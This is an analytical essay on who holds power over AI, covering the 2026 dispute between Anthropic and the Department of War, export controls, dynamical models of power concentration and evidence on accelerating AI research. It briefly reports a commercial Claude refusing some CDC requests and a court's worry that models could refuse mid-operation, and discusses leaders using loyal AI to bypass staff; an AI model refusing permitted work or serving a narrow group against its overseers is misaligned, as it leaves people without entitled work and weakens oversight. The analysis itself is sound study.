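A dispute in 2026 tested both kinds of power. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, which are largely undisputed. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, was using Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two.

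On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers who might let an adversary sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

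The two designations went to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's ban, the order to contractors and one designation within about a month. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s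 Case Next?*).

Neither side could command the other. The department could cancel contracts and, under the surviving designation, exclude Anthropic from military procurement, but it could not get the company to accept its terms. Hegseth chose to exclude Anthropic rather than try to compel it. The courts made the government suspend a ban that the president had personally announced, and the government complied for more than five months while it fought the case.

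Anthropic had less power over the department than its contract implied. It could not see how the department used Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model once it had delivered it, so it had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions. It could still refuse to sign a new contract and withhold its next model, which gave it some leverage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, his chief negotiator wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA were using Anthropic's new model, Mythos.

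The appeals court majority worried that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Lin found that Anthropic has no remote control over a delivered model, but this answers only part of the concern, because a model can also refuse requests without anyone intervening. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic argues that if the decision stands, American companies risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. That risk would give the department more power over every AI supplier, including those it never designates.

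### Orders that cross borders

The American government also has power over compute outside the United States. It restricts exports of advanced AI chips and can attach conditions to export licences. It can therefore make a data-centre operator in another country choose between American chips and Chinese customers, although it cannot give orders to a Chinese lab.

Control over compute in one country could slow Chinese developers down, and with them the spread of model weights everywhere. Companies such as DeepSeek, Z AI and MiniMax publish the weights of models that are only a few months behind the best closed ones, according to Artificial Analysis scores.

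China's government keeps a list of technologies that companies may export only with permission, or not at all. Officials could use such a list to stop a Chinese company from installing a new model on servers abroad, but they could hardly enforce a ban on weights that people worldwide have already downloaded.

The United States can withhold future chips and China can withhold future models, but both governments have less power over chips and models that have already been shipped or released. Both also depend on companies that could lose money by obeying them.

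### Who can overrule a lab's management

A company's shareholders normally elect the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Altman's return to OpenAI showed that this power may be ineffective if the staff side with the person dismissed. Employees can also restrain management. Several told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety, and a lab that still needs its researchers has to take the threat of resignations seriously.

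Stead and Hobbs expect this check to weaken if a company's leaders can use loyal AI systems to carry out their plans without senior staff's cooperation. A parent company can withdraw compute from a lab it owns. A court can block an order to a lab, as Lin did, and a government can threaten a lab's sales or try to compel it. These outsiders cannot easily act against decisions they do not know about, so management has the most power over unreleased models.

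### Which holdings look durable

The evidence so far suggests that the ability to replace an asset lasts longer than the asset itself. A model's lead over public rivals disappears in months, and an owner's share of compute shrinks as soon as others add chips faster. TSMC's position is much harder to reproduce, because a rival needs factories as well as a good design. Nvidia's position looks less secure, since Google already designs most of the chips it uses. The five big cloud companies also seem well placed, but the data on their rising share cover less than two years, all during an investment boom. Their advantage could shrink quickly if investors stopped funding that boom.

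Authority is durable in a different way. The president's ban on Anthropic lasted about a month, but Congress can still write procurement law, the department can still choose its suppliers, and courts can still overrule both. These powers are much older than the AI industry. They would matter less if officials could no longer inspect the most capable models or if a company could safely ignore them, but nothing in the Anthropic case shows that either has happened.

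Unreleased models are the holdings whose lasting importance is hardest to judge. If they are only a few months ahead of competitors' models, competitors will catch up as they have before. But if a lab can use each model to build a better one faster than its competitors can, even a short period of exclusive possession could give it a lasting advantage.

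## When a small difference in power changes the end state

A short lead in AI may disappear as rivals catch up, or it may widen and last because power makes it easier to gain more power. Mathematical models can show which assumptions produce each result. Nobody has fitted the models below to data about AI, so they can test the logic of the third premise, that who holds power affects the end state, but not whether it is true.

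### Dependence, sensitivity and chaos

The long-run outcome depends on the initial allocation of power if different allocations lead to different end states. This requires at least two basins of attraction, each a set of initial allocations that lead to the same end state, but it implies little about whether a small difference in initial power changes the outcome.

A small difference in the starting point changes the outcome only if the start is near a basin boundary, like the ball on the ridge. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models people who hand tasks to AI. The model has two stable outcomes: people keep their skills and delegate little, or they lose their skills and delegate everything. Between these outcomes is a saddle, a balance point like the top of a mountain pass, where the ground falls towards it along the ridge and away from it on either side. A start exactly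 on the boundary leads to the saddle, but a slight shift to one side leads to the high-skill outcome and a slight shift to the other leads to the low-skill one.

In a chaotic system, two paths that start almost identically move apart exponentially on average, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent, and the system never settles into a fixed state or a regular cycle. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025), a study of two linked model nerve cells, uses a positive exponent as the test for chaos and separately treats uncertainty about which long-run pattern the cells will reach. A system can have a sensitive boundary without being chaotic. The main models below cannot be chaotic because they track only two quantities, which change smoothly under fixed rules.

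The argument for shaping early allocations of power in the AI transition assumes that the long-run outcome depends on them. It requires the outcome to be sensitive to small differences only if the feasible reallocations are small. Chaotic dynamics would weaken the argument, because nobody could tell in advance what a reallocation would do.

Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues (2016) point out in *Basin entropy* that the end state can be hard to predict even when a system follows fixed rules, because some boundaries between basins (the sets of starting points that lead to each end state) are jagged at every scale. *Frustration induced transient chaos, fractal and riddled basins* (2019) distinguishes two such cases. If the boundary is fractal, measuring the starting point more precisely improves the prediction. If the basins are riddled, meaning that each is full of points belonging to another,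 the end state stays uncertain however precise the measurement. The models below have smooth boundaries, which is the most favourable case for anyone who wants to steer the outcome.

### A contest between state and society

*The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) presents a detailed model of how a starting balance of power can determine the long-run outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson wanted to explain why countries with similar geography, economies and enemies developed very different states. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2023) uses the model to compare Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro.

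The model has two sides, an elite that controls the state and a civil society made up of everyone else. State capacity, *s*, is the ability to tax, enforce laws and carry out decisions across the country. Society's capacity, *x*, is people's ability to organise and act together, for example through associations, protests and strikes. Both run from 0 to 1. Each capacity wears away at a constant rate δ unless its owner invests:

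dx/dt = iₓ − δ

ds/dt = iₛ − δ

The two sides compete for the country's output, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if *s* is at least *x* plus a random term that represents luck. Good and bad luck are equally likely, and small amounts of luck are more likely than large ones. The elite's chance of winning is therefore *H*(*s* − *x*), where *H* is the cumulative distribution of luck.

A little extra capacity is worth what it adds to a side's chance of winning. That value is h(s − x), the height of the bell-shaped curve that describes luck, measured at the current gap between the sides. It is always the same for both sides, and it is greatest when they are level, because a small advantage is then most likely to decide the result. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to invest in a close race. In a one-sided race, a little extra capacity is unlikely to change the result, so neither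 side invests much.

Investment has an ordinary cost, c(i), which rises more steeply the more a side invests. While a side's power is below a threshold γ, each unit it invests costs an extra (γ − x) for society or (γ − s) for the elite. A country's first tax office, for example, needs trained staff, records and a way of monitoring its collectors, but once these exist it can expand more cheaply. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the same is true of a society's first national organisations.

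Each side invests up to the point where one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. If both sides care only about the present contest, the result is:

dx/dt = max{ (cₓ′)⁻¹( h(x − s) − max{γₓ − x, 0} ), 0 } − δ

ds/dt = max{ (cₛ′)⁻¹( h(s − x) − max{γₛ − s, 0} ), 0 } − δ

Society's growth equals its investment minus wear. Society invests at the level where the ordinary marginal cost, c′, equals the value of extra capacity, h, minus the extra charge that applies if society is below its threshold.

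Under some technical assumptions, Acemoglu and Robinson prove that this system has exactly three stable end states. In an inclusive state, both capacities reach their maximum of 1. In a despotic state, society's capacity falls to 0 and the state's capacity settles between its threshold and 1. In a weak state, the state's capacity falls to 0 and society's capacity settles between its own threshold and 1.

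The working paper's simulated example shows how this happens. It uses cₓ = 3.25i², cₛ = 3i², γₓ = 0.35, γₛ = 0.4 and δ = 0.1, with luck varying between −1 and 1. If both sides start at 0.6, extra capacity has its highest possible value, 1, and both grow until they reach the maximum. If society starts at 0.2 and the state at 0.8, extra capacity is worth only 0.35. Neither side then invests enough to offset wear, but society falls faster because it is below its threshold, where the extra charge applies. Once society has reached 0, the state declines to about 0.44 and stays there. The despotic state therefore ends up with less than half the capacity of the inclusive one, because it no longer has to compete with society.

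### Opposite effects of the same shock

Suppose that a war or a new technology suddenly adds 0.3 to state capacity. Applying the equations to the same example gives these results for three countries:

| Society's capacity at the start | State capacity at the start | End state without the shock | End state with the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | Weak | Weak |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | Weak | Inclusive |
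| 0.3 | 0.5 | Inclusive | Despotic |

The shock makes no lasting difference to the first country. In the second, it brings the state's power close enough to society's to start a race that strengthens both, and long-run state capacity rises from 0 to 1. In the third, where the race was already under way, it puts the state so far ahead that society stops competing, and long-run state capacity falls from 1 to 0.44.

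A shock can also change a country's long-run outcome without immediately changing anyone's power, by moving the boundaries between the basins. Acemoglu and Robinson show that if society's capacity becomes more important for economic output, these boundaries shift, and a country that was on course for an inclusive state can then be in the basin of the weak one.

In this model, therefore, strengthening governments against AI companies, or companies against governments, does not always have the same effect. Giving a government agency its own data centre might help create a balance of power in one country and destroy an existing one in another.

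In the basic model, the inclusive basin always lies between the other two. Yet Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge several cases in earlier history in which a society passed directly from a despotic state to a weak one. To allow for this, they also tried a version in which the extra charge depends on which side is behind, and by how much. When both capacities are below the threshold, the gap between them, z = x − s, then grows on its own:

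dz/dt = 2z / c″(δ)

With the costs assumed in this version, the gap doubles about every six time units. Where both sides have almost nothing, there is no inclusive basin, and whichever side is slightly ahead ends up dominant. This version may be the better guide to AI if governments' ability to control the technology and the public's ability to contest its use are both still undeveloped. Small early differences would then matter more than they do in the basic model.

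### Two holders and the strength of rivalry

A simpler model makes it easier to see when a gap grows. It is only an illustration, with numbers chosen for convenience. Let *x* and *y* be the power of two holders, such as two companies or two governments:

dx/dt = x(1 − x − ay)

dy/dt = y(1 − y − ax)

Biologists call this a competitive Lotka–Volterra system and use it for species that compete for food. A holder without a rival grows until its power reaches 1. The number *a* measures how much each holder's power restricts the other's growth, compared with how much it restricts its own. Two companies with separate customers and suppliers would have a low *a*. The value would be above 1 if each company could buy up the chips the other needs or persuade a government to shut the other out.

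Two short calculations show what happens. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the growth of the gap, and dividing each equation by its own holder's power before subtracting gives the growth of the ratio:

d(x − y)/dt = (x − y)(1 − x − y)

d ln(x/y)/dt = (a − 1)(x − y)

If *a* is below 1, the ratio of the leader's power to the follower's shrinks until they are equal. If *a* is above 1, the ratio keeps growing until the leader has everything. The two are in balance when each has 1/(1 + a), and near that point the gap between them grows at the rate (a − 1)/(a + 1).

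| Strength of rivalry (a) | Power of each at the balance point | A small gap near that point | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | Halves every 2.1 time units | Both keep 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | Halves every 27 | Both keep 0.51 |
| 1.05 | 0.49 | Doubles every 28 | The leader takes all |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | Doubles every 3.5 | The leader takes all |

With a = 0.5, both holders end at two-thirds as long as each starts with some power, even if the first starts with ninety times as much as the second. With a = 1.5, the gap between them grows at a rate of 0.2 near the balance point. If they start at 0.405 and 0.395, the gap grows from 0.01 to about 0.16 in 14 time units. A small holder with no rival would double its power in 0.7 time units. If that doubling took a year, the gap between two closely matched rivals would double every five years.

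The same starting gap thus disappears in one case and determines the outcome in the other. How much a gap matters depends on the strength of the rivalry as well as on the starting point, much as the result in Sytsma's simulations depended on the strength of the feedback. Anyone who says that a six-month lead in AI will be decisive is therefore also making a claim about *a*, the strength of the rivalry.

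When *a* is exactly 1, the ratio between the holders' power never changes. A holder that starts with 60 percent of the power ends with 60 percent, and moving five points from one holder to the other at the start changes the final division by five points. The outcome therefore depends on the starting division, whatever it is, but a small difference at the start isn't magnified.

Kavadar, Demirci and Isik (2026), in *Near-critical interior dynamics in a model of state–society interaction*, apply a more general form of the same equations to Acemoglu and Robinson's subject. In their version, the two sides can restrict each other to different degrees and adjust at different speeds. They consider only cases in which both sides survive, so both rivalry coefficients are below 1. As the product of the coefficients approaches 1, the system takes longer to settle, and the two sides can stay close together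 for a long time before they reach their final levels. Kavadar and colleagues suggest that a fragile balance between state and society may be a slow stretch of this kind, in which the country is moving toward the only stable outcome.

Their mathematics is sound, but their numerical example illustrates it poorly. They describe coefficients of 0.48 and 0.55 as close to the threshold, although the product is only 0.26. With those values, a deviation halves about every 2.2 time units, almost as fast as in the table's first row. The middle rows are better examples of slow change. Over five time units, a small gap would shrink by about 12 percent with a = 0.95 and grow by about 13 percent with a = 1.05. Someone observing the AI transition with imperfect measurements could easily mistake one case for the other, although the first leads to equality and the second to total dominance.

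Other models also differ over how much the starting point matters. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a race between AI capability and prevention, with a saddle point from which departures double about every four time units. A simulated run that starts with low capability and high prevention is contained, while one that starts with high capability and low prevention runs away. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, finds that either too little or too much governance can lead to bad outcomes, including domination. *The Narrow Corridor of Stable Solutions in an Extended Osipov–Lanchester Model* (2025) adapts equations first written for battles and finds that the way state and society affect each other determines whether the result is democracy, autocracy or anarchy. These results follow from assumptions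 that nobody has measured, so the number of models with a boundary between outcomes is not evidence that the real world has one.

### When nobody knows where the boundary is

In the two-holder model with strong rivalry, the boundary is where the holders have equal power, but real rivals differ in their costs, allies and speed. A holder that grows faster could win despite starting with less power, which would move the boundary in its favour. Nobody can observe the boundary directly, so anyone deciding whether to move some power from one holder to another has to guess where it is.

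Suppose a holder wins if its share of power exceeds some threshold, and estimates of that threshold follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Moving the holder from 47.5 to 52.5 percent changes the end state only if the threshold lies between those two figures, which has about a 10 percent chance. For a shift of the same size around 90 percent, two standard deviations above the mean, the chance is only about 1 percent. In each case, the chance is roughly the size of the shift multiplied by the height of the probability curve at that point (0.05 × 2.0 and 0.05 × 0.27, respectively).

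These figures assume there is a boundary. If there is a 50 percent chance that rivalry is strong enough to create one, the 10 percent becomes 5 percent. That could still justify a great deal of effort when a lasting world order is at stake, but it is much weaker than the claim that a small shift in power will decide the future.

Better knowledge would make it easier to direct the effort. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 20, the move across the best guess would have a 38 percent chance of changing the end state, and the move around 90 percent would have almost no chance of doing so.

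Acemoglu and Robinson's model has two boundaries, which complicates matters further. Suppose that, for a given level of society's capacity, the best guess is that the state ends up weak if its own capacity is below 0.3, inclusive between 0.3 and 0.7, and despotic above 0.7. Suppose also that the uncertainty about each boundary has a standard deviation of 0.2. Raising state capacity from 0.475 to 0.525 then has about a 6 percent chance of changing the eventual outcome from weak to inclusive, and the same chance of changing it from inclusive to despotic. A reformer who knew only this would have no reason to expect the change to do more good than harm.

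### The narrow corridor and AGI

Acemoglu and Robinson use the term "narrow corridor" for the space in which state and society keep each other in check. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could push free societies out of this corridor, toward either a state that dominates its citizens (a "despotic Leviathan") or one too weak to keep order or protect rights (an "absent Leviathan").

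Easy monitoring can lead to despotism. Many laws are tolerable partly because officials enforce them with discretion. In 2022, American regulators had Tesla recall a version of its self-driving software that rolled through stop signs. Human drivers regularly do the same at empty junctions, and traffic officers can choose not to ticket them. Bullock and colleagues worry that AI could bring this strictness to ordinary life, with systems that watch every camera feed and punish every minor offence. They also expect agencies to use centralised software in place of officials who exercise judgement, which could leave very few people in control.

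The state could become too weak if AI spreads faster among individuals and private groups than within government. People could use it to create complicated financial structures or false identities that officials cannot trace. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any government agency could monitor. Malicious groups could also use AI to interfere in elections or organise insurgencies.

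Bullock and colleagues think the corridor is narrow because both sides constantly try to expand their power and because new technology can upset the balance from outside. The right balance also differs between countries, so one country cannot simply copy another's institutions. They do not write down a model or estimate how close any country is to the edge, so they identify possible directions of change but do not show that a small change would be enough to push a country out of the corridor.

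Putting their examples into Acemoglu and Robinson's equations shows why the direction is hard to predict. Better surveillance would raise state capacity, which could help or harm depending on the starting point. AI agents that make new organisations cheap to set up would lower the threshold γ, so the weaker side would be less likely to give up. But if AI made a conflict's outcome easier to predict, luck would matter less and the corridor would narrow. In the example above, both sides can keep growing if the gap between them is below about 0.40 and both are above their thresholds. Halving the range of luck lowers the limit on the gap to about 0.31.

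The categories "state" and "society" are also too broad. *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive* (Dixit, 2021), a review of Acemoglu and Robinson's book on the corridor, argues that each needs to be broken down to show the interactions within and between them. The problem is worse with AI. Bullock and colleagues attribute their second danger to non-state actors in general, but a company with the only copy of the best model has little in common with a trade union or a neighbourhood association. The company's growing power could weaken both the state and the public, which a two-sided model cannot represent.

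### Foresight and bargaining

The main objection to all these models is that real governments and companies can see where a race is heading. A side that expects to lose everything has good reason to invest heavily before it is too late, or to make a deal.

Acemoglu and Robinson find that foresight can remove the bad outcomes. If both sides are patient enough, the inclusive state is the only stable end state. A society with no capacity would then accept a period of difficult organising, because it would benefit for much longer once it had passed the threshold. The despotic and weak states survive only if the two sides heavily discount the future.

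In the simulated example, the players have to be extremely impatient. The despotic and weak states are sure to survive when the discount rate is above 60. At that rate, a generation is so short that a neglected capacity would lose less than 0.2 percent of its full range before the generation ended. At a rate of 30, the dynamics are very different. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that impatience is reasonable because ruling families may die out and wars may destroy their states. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that real rulers are as impatient as the example requires. The objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that state and society have three possible end states.

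In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the weaker side can always start to rebuild, and patience helps because the effort eventually pays off. That reasoning is weaker where a single defeat is final. A company that has lost its chips, staff and right to operate may be unable to rebuild. If losing is permanent, a patient company has even more reason to fight for an early lead, so foresight could intensify the rivalry.

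Bargaining does not automatically remove the incentive to build up capacity. Acemoglu and Robinson note that it is "immaterial" to their results whether the two sides fight or divide the output according to their chances of winning. If they divide it this way, a side that improves its chance of victory gets a larger share.

In the boundary calculation, a holder with 47.5 percent of the power and the same 20-point uncertainty has about a 45 percent chance of winning everything, while one with 52.5 percent has about a 55 percent chance. If the holders settle by dividing the prize according to these chances, moving five points of power shifts ten points of the prize for certain, instead of creating a 10 percent chance of shifting all of it. A settlement can remove the sudden jump at the boundary, but the outcome still depends on the starting allocation.

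To stop the race itself, the two sides would have to agree to limit their future power and keep to the agreement even when one of them could gain by breaking it. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI could make this easier. AI agents could gather information, negotiate and enforce terms at low cost, and new kinds of contract could bind people to their promises. If they are right, the objection will become stronger as AI improves. But they stress that much depends on who controls these tools. A weaker party would have little reason to trust an agreement that its rival's systems enforced. It can also obtain good terms only while it has something the stronger party needs.

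## How long the window stays open

A window opens when someone gains the means to reallocate power in a way that could change the end state, and closes when nobody has such means any more. Different people can have different windows. Shareholders who object to a company's plans may lose their chance when its chief executive no longer needs their money, while a president who can nationalise the company still has one. The argument as a whole depends on when the last window closes.

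### Compute, weights and authority

A single leak or publication permanently ends exclusive possession of a model's weights, so anyone who wants to keep them in few hands has to act before that happens. There is much more time to spread the weights, because a willing holder can publish them on any day. Both periods start again with each new model.

Compute is easiest to redistribute while the total is growing fast. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, 62 percent of the computing power that will exist a year from now is not yet in use, so whoever allocates the new chips can change shares without taking existing chips from anyone. According to Epoch AI, 72 percent of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China. If China wanted 30 percent of the total within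 a year, it would need about 43 percent of the new chips. American export controls make that unlikely, though it is mathematically possible. If the total grew by only 20 percent a year, China could not reach that share within a year even with all of the new chips. The window for compute could therefore close simply because the building boom ends.

How quickly a government can act depends on which branch is acting. President Trump banned Anthropic from federal agencies in a day, a judge suspended the ban within about a month, and a new statute usually takes years. These windows can reopen, because an election may bring in people who use the same powers differently. They close for good only if government orders stop having any effect, for example because officials depend on a company too heavily to punish it.

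### The width of a window

Suppose that two holders differ in power by D, that the gap grows at a constant rate r, and that R is the largest gap anyone could still close. After a time t, the gap is D·e^(rt). The window closes when this equals R, so it lasts for

t = ln(R/D) / r

Take a gap of 0.02, a largest closable gap of 0.2 and a growth rate of 0.2, which is the rate for a small gap in the earlier two-holder model with strong rivalry. The window then lasts about 11.5 time units. If a unit is a year, changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

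| Change to the example | Length of the window in years |
|---|---|
| No change | 11.5 |
| R is twice as large (0.4) | 15.0 |
| D is twice as large (0.04) | 8.0 |
| r is twice as large (0.4) | 5.8 |
| R grows at a rate of 0.1 | 23.0 |
| R shrinks at a rate of 0.1 | 7.7 |

Doubling R, the size of the gap that people can close, adds only three and a half years, because the length of the window depends on the logarithm of R. Doubling r, the rate at which the gap grows, halves the window. In the last two rows, R also grows, so the formula uses r minus the growth rate of R in place of r. If AI strengthens the governments and rivals who might intervene as fast as it strengthens the leader, the window never closes.

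The formula assumes that a gap can grow exponentially forever, but no holder can have more than all the power. This hardly matters for small gaps. The two-holder model takes about 11.6 years to go from 0.02 to 0.2, compared with 11.5 under the formula. A change in the growth rate r matters more. If r doubles after five years, the window closes after 8.3 years instead of 11.5, and anyone who had measured the gap during those first five years would have expected more time. Luck can also reverse a gap as small as 0.02, so the formula is least reliable at the start, when the most time remains. If r is zero or negative, there is no deadline, because the follower keeps pace or catches up without help.

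### What the evidence on speed measures

The argument is most sensitive to errors in r, the rate at which one holder pulls away from another, so it needs good evidence on that rate. Most of the published evidence is instead about how fast AI improves. If two developers both double their models' performance every seven months, the leader stays the same number of months ahead and the ratio between their models' performance stays constant.

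The most striking recent figures are for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using test text from OpenAI's own code. He published them even though competitors would learn where OpenAI stood, because he wants developers to have a shared measure for safety standards. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

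This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast, because loss describes a model before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that models learn to solve science problems and write code in this later stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a period of great progress.

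The sudden bend in 2026 may also have a mundane cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. If so, the curve is steep partly because of a research backlog, and it should flatten when the backlog runs out. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

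Broader measures of ability show smaller changes. Epoch AI examined four and found that three had sped up. On those three, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier models. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Two general indexes do not show the 2026 acceleration either. A tentative explanation from METR's researchers, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also getting harder as models improve.

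Compute is easier to count, but the totals cover the whole world and don't measure the gap between any two holders. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the combined power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster still, 4.6-fold in the year that Li studied. This growth does affect gaps between holders, because an owner of old chips is falling behind faster than a count of raw computing power would show.

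Evidence from inside a laboratory bears more directly on r. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on confidential material about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders cannot check these conclusions properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

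Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration in its own safety policy. The policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI automation of the research as a plausible cause. She adds that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounded, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

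If AI did all AI research, its software might improve very quickly without any new chips, a process called a software intelligence explosion. In August 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a chance of about 60 percent that it would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten. Suppose a rival is four months behind when the explosion starts and keeps moving at the old pace. After a year it would be more than two years behind in the first case and more than nine in the second. In the time most governments take to complete a public consultation, such a gap could grow too large for them to close.

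Davidson and Houlden's figures depend on how much AI software can improve before it reaches a limit. They asked interviewees to guess how much, and called the results especially speculative. Whether an intelligence explosion will start is also uncertain. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance that one starts within ten years at over one in three. He expects the technologies that could make an allocation of power permanent to arrive in quick succession after that.

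### How long leads have lasted

So far, laboratories have held their leads only briefly. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that the pseudonymous writer began in 2024, traces each company's best scores on Epoch AI's index of ability. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and for a while it was well ahead. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, and the company then caught up and took the lead.

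OpenAI's lead disappeared, whereas a self-reinforcing lead would have grown. Closed models' lead over open-weight ones has not grown much either. This evidence excludes unreleased models and mostly predates the period in which AI could do much AI research.

nostalgebraist and METR also disagree about the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. METR mostly credits AI's contribution to research. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, because each company sped up once and by a similar amount. The disagreement matters for the window. Rivals can learn a training technique, so a lead that rests on one runs out. A lead that rests on models improving their successors could grow.

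Developers could also lengthen the window on purpose. Pachocki has proposed common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would stop the leader first and give others time to catch up, so the gap would shrink rather than just grow more slowly. But loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning. Lorica describes Anthropic's concern that developers would push harder on that stage or use the wait to find better training methods.

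### The pace of laws and organisations

The European Commission proposed the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, in January 2012. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and began applying it in May 2018. Compute growing 2.6-fold a year would increase about 45-fold in the four years between proposal and adoption. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models before the act entered into force in August 2024.

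Such delays reduce the time available to act. If a law takes four years to have any effect, its supporters must start within seven and a half years in the 11.5-year example, and within two years if the gap grows twice as fast. Legislatures can shorten the delay by giving an agency standing powers in advance, as they do with medicines, so that it can handle new problems without a new statute each time.

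Slow adoption may also keep the window open longer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) regard advanced AI as transformative but expect the pace of human and organisational change to limit its effects more than the pace of capability progress does. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier classed AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic model still has to retrain its doctors, rewrite its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. If most organisations are like this, a developer's technical lead turns into economic or military power slowly, and r stays low even while models improve fast.

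Kapoor and colleagues' view fits hospitals and ministries better than it fits an AI laboratory, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. METR's assessment of Anthropic concerned that use. A company could therefore pull far ahead of other developers while its products were still spreading slowly through the economy. Governments are slow too, so whatever delays the leader's gain in power is likely to delay their response. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say existing institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform.

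### A simulation that closes the window in 2027

Few people have predicted when the window will close. One person did so in a simulation submitted to an online forum in 2026. The forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing, but the post's assumptions are explicit enough to test. In the base case, the window closes around 2027, and around 2031 the leading AI companies together pass 60 percent of economic power, which the author treats as the point of crisis.

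The simulation calculates the companies' power by multiplying their technical lead, the value of the labour they replace and their market share. Visible unemployment makes the public aware of the problem after a year and a half, and new policy follows two and a half years later. Lobbying then weakens the policy. The effective response is the policy's strength multiplied by one minus the degree of capture, meaning the companies' hold over their regulators. In every scenario, that response is below 8 percent of its possible strength when the crisis comes.

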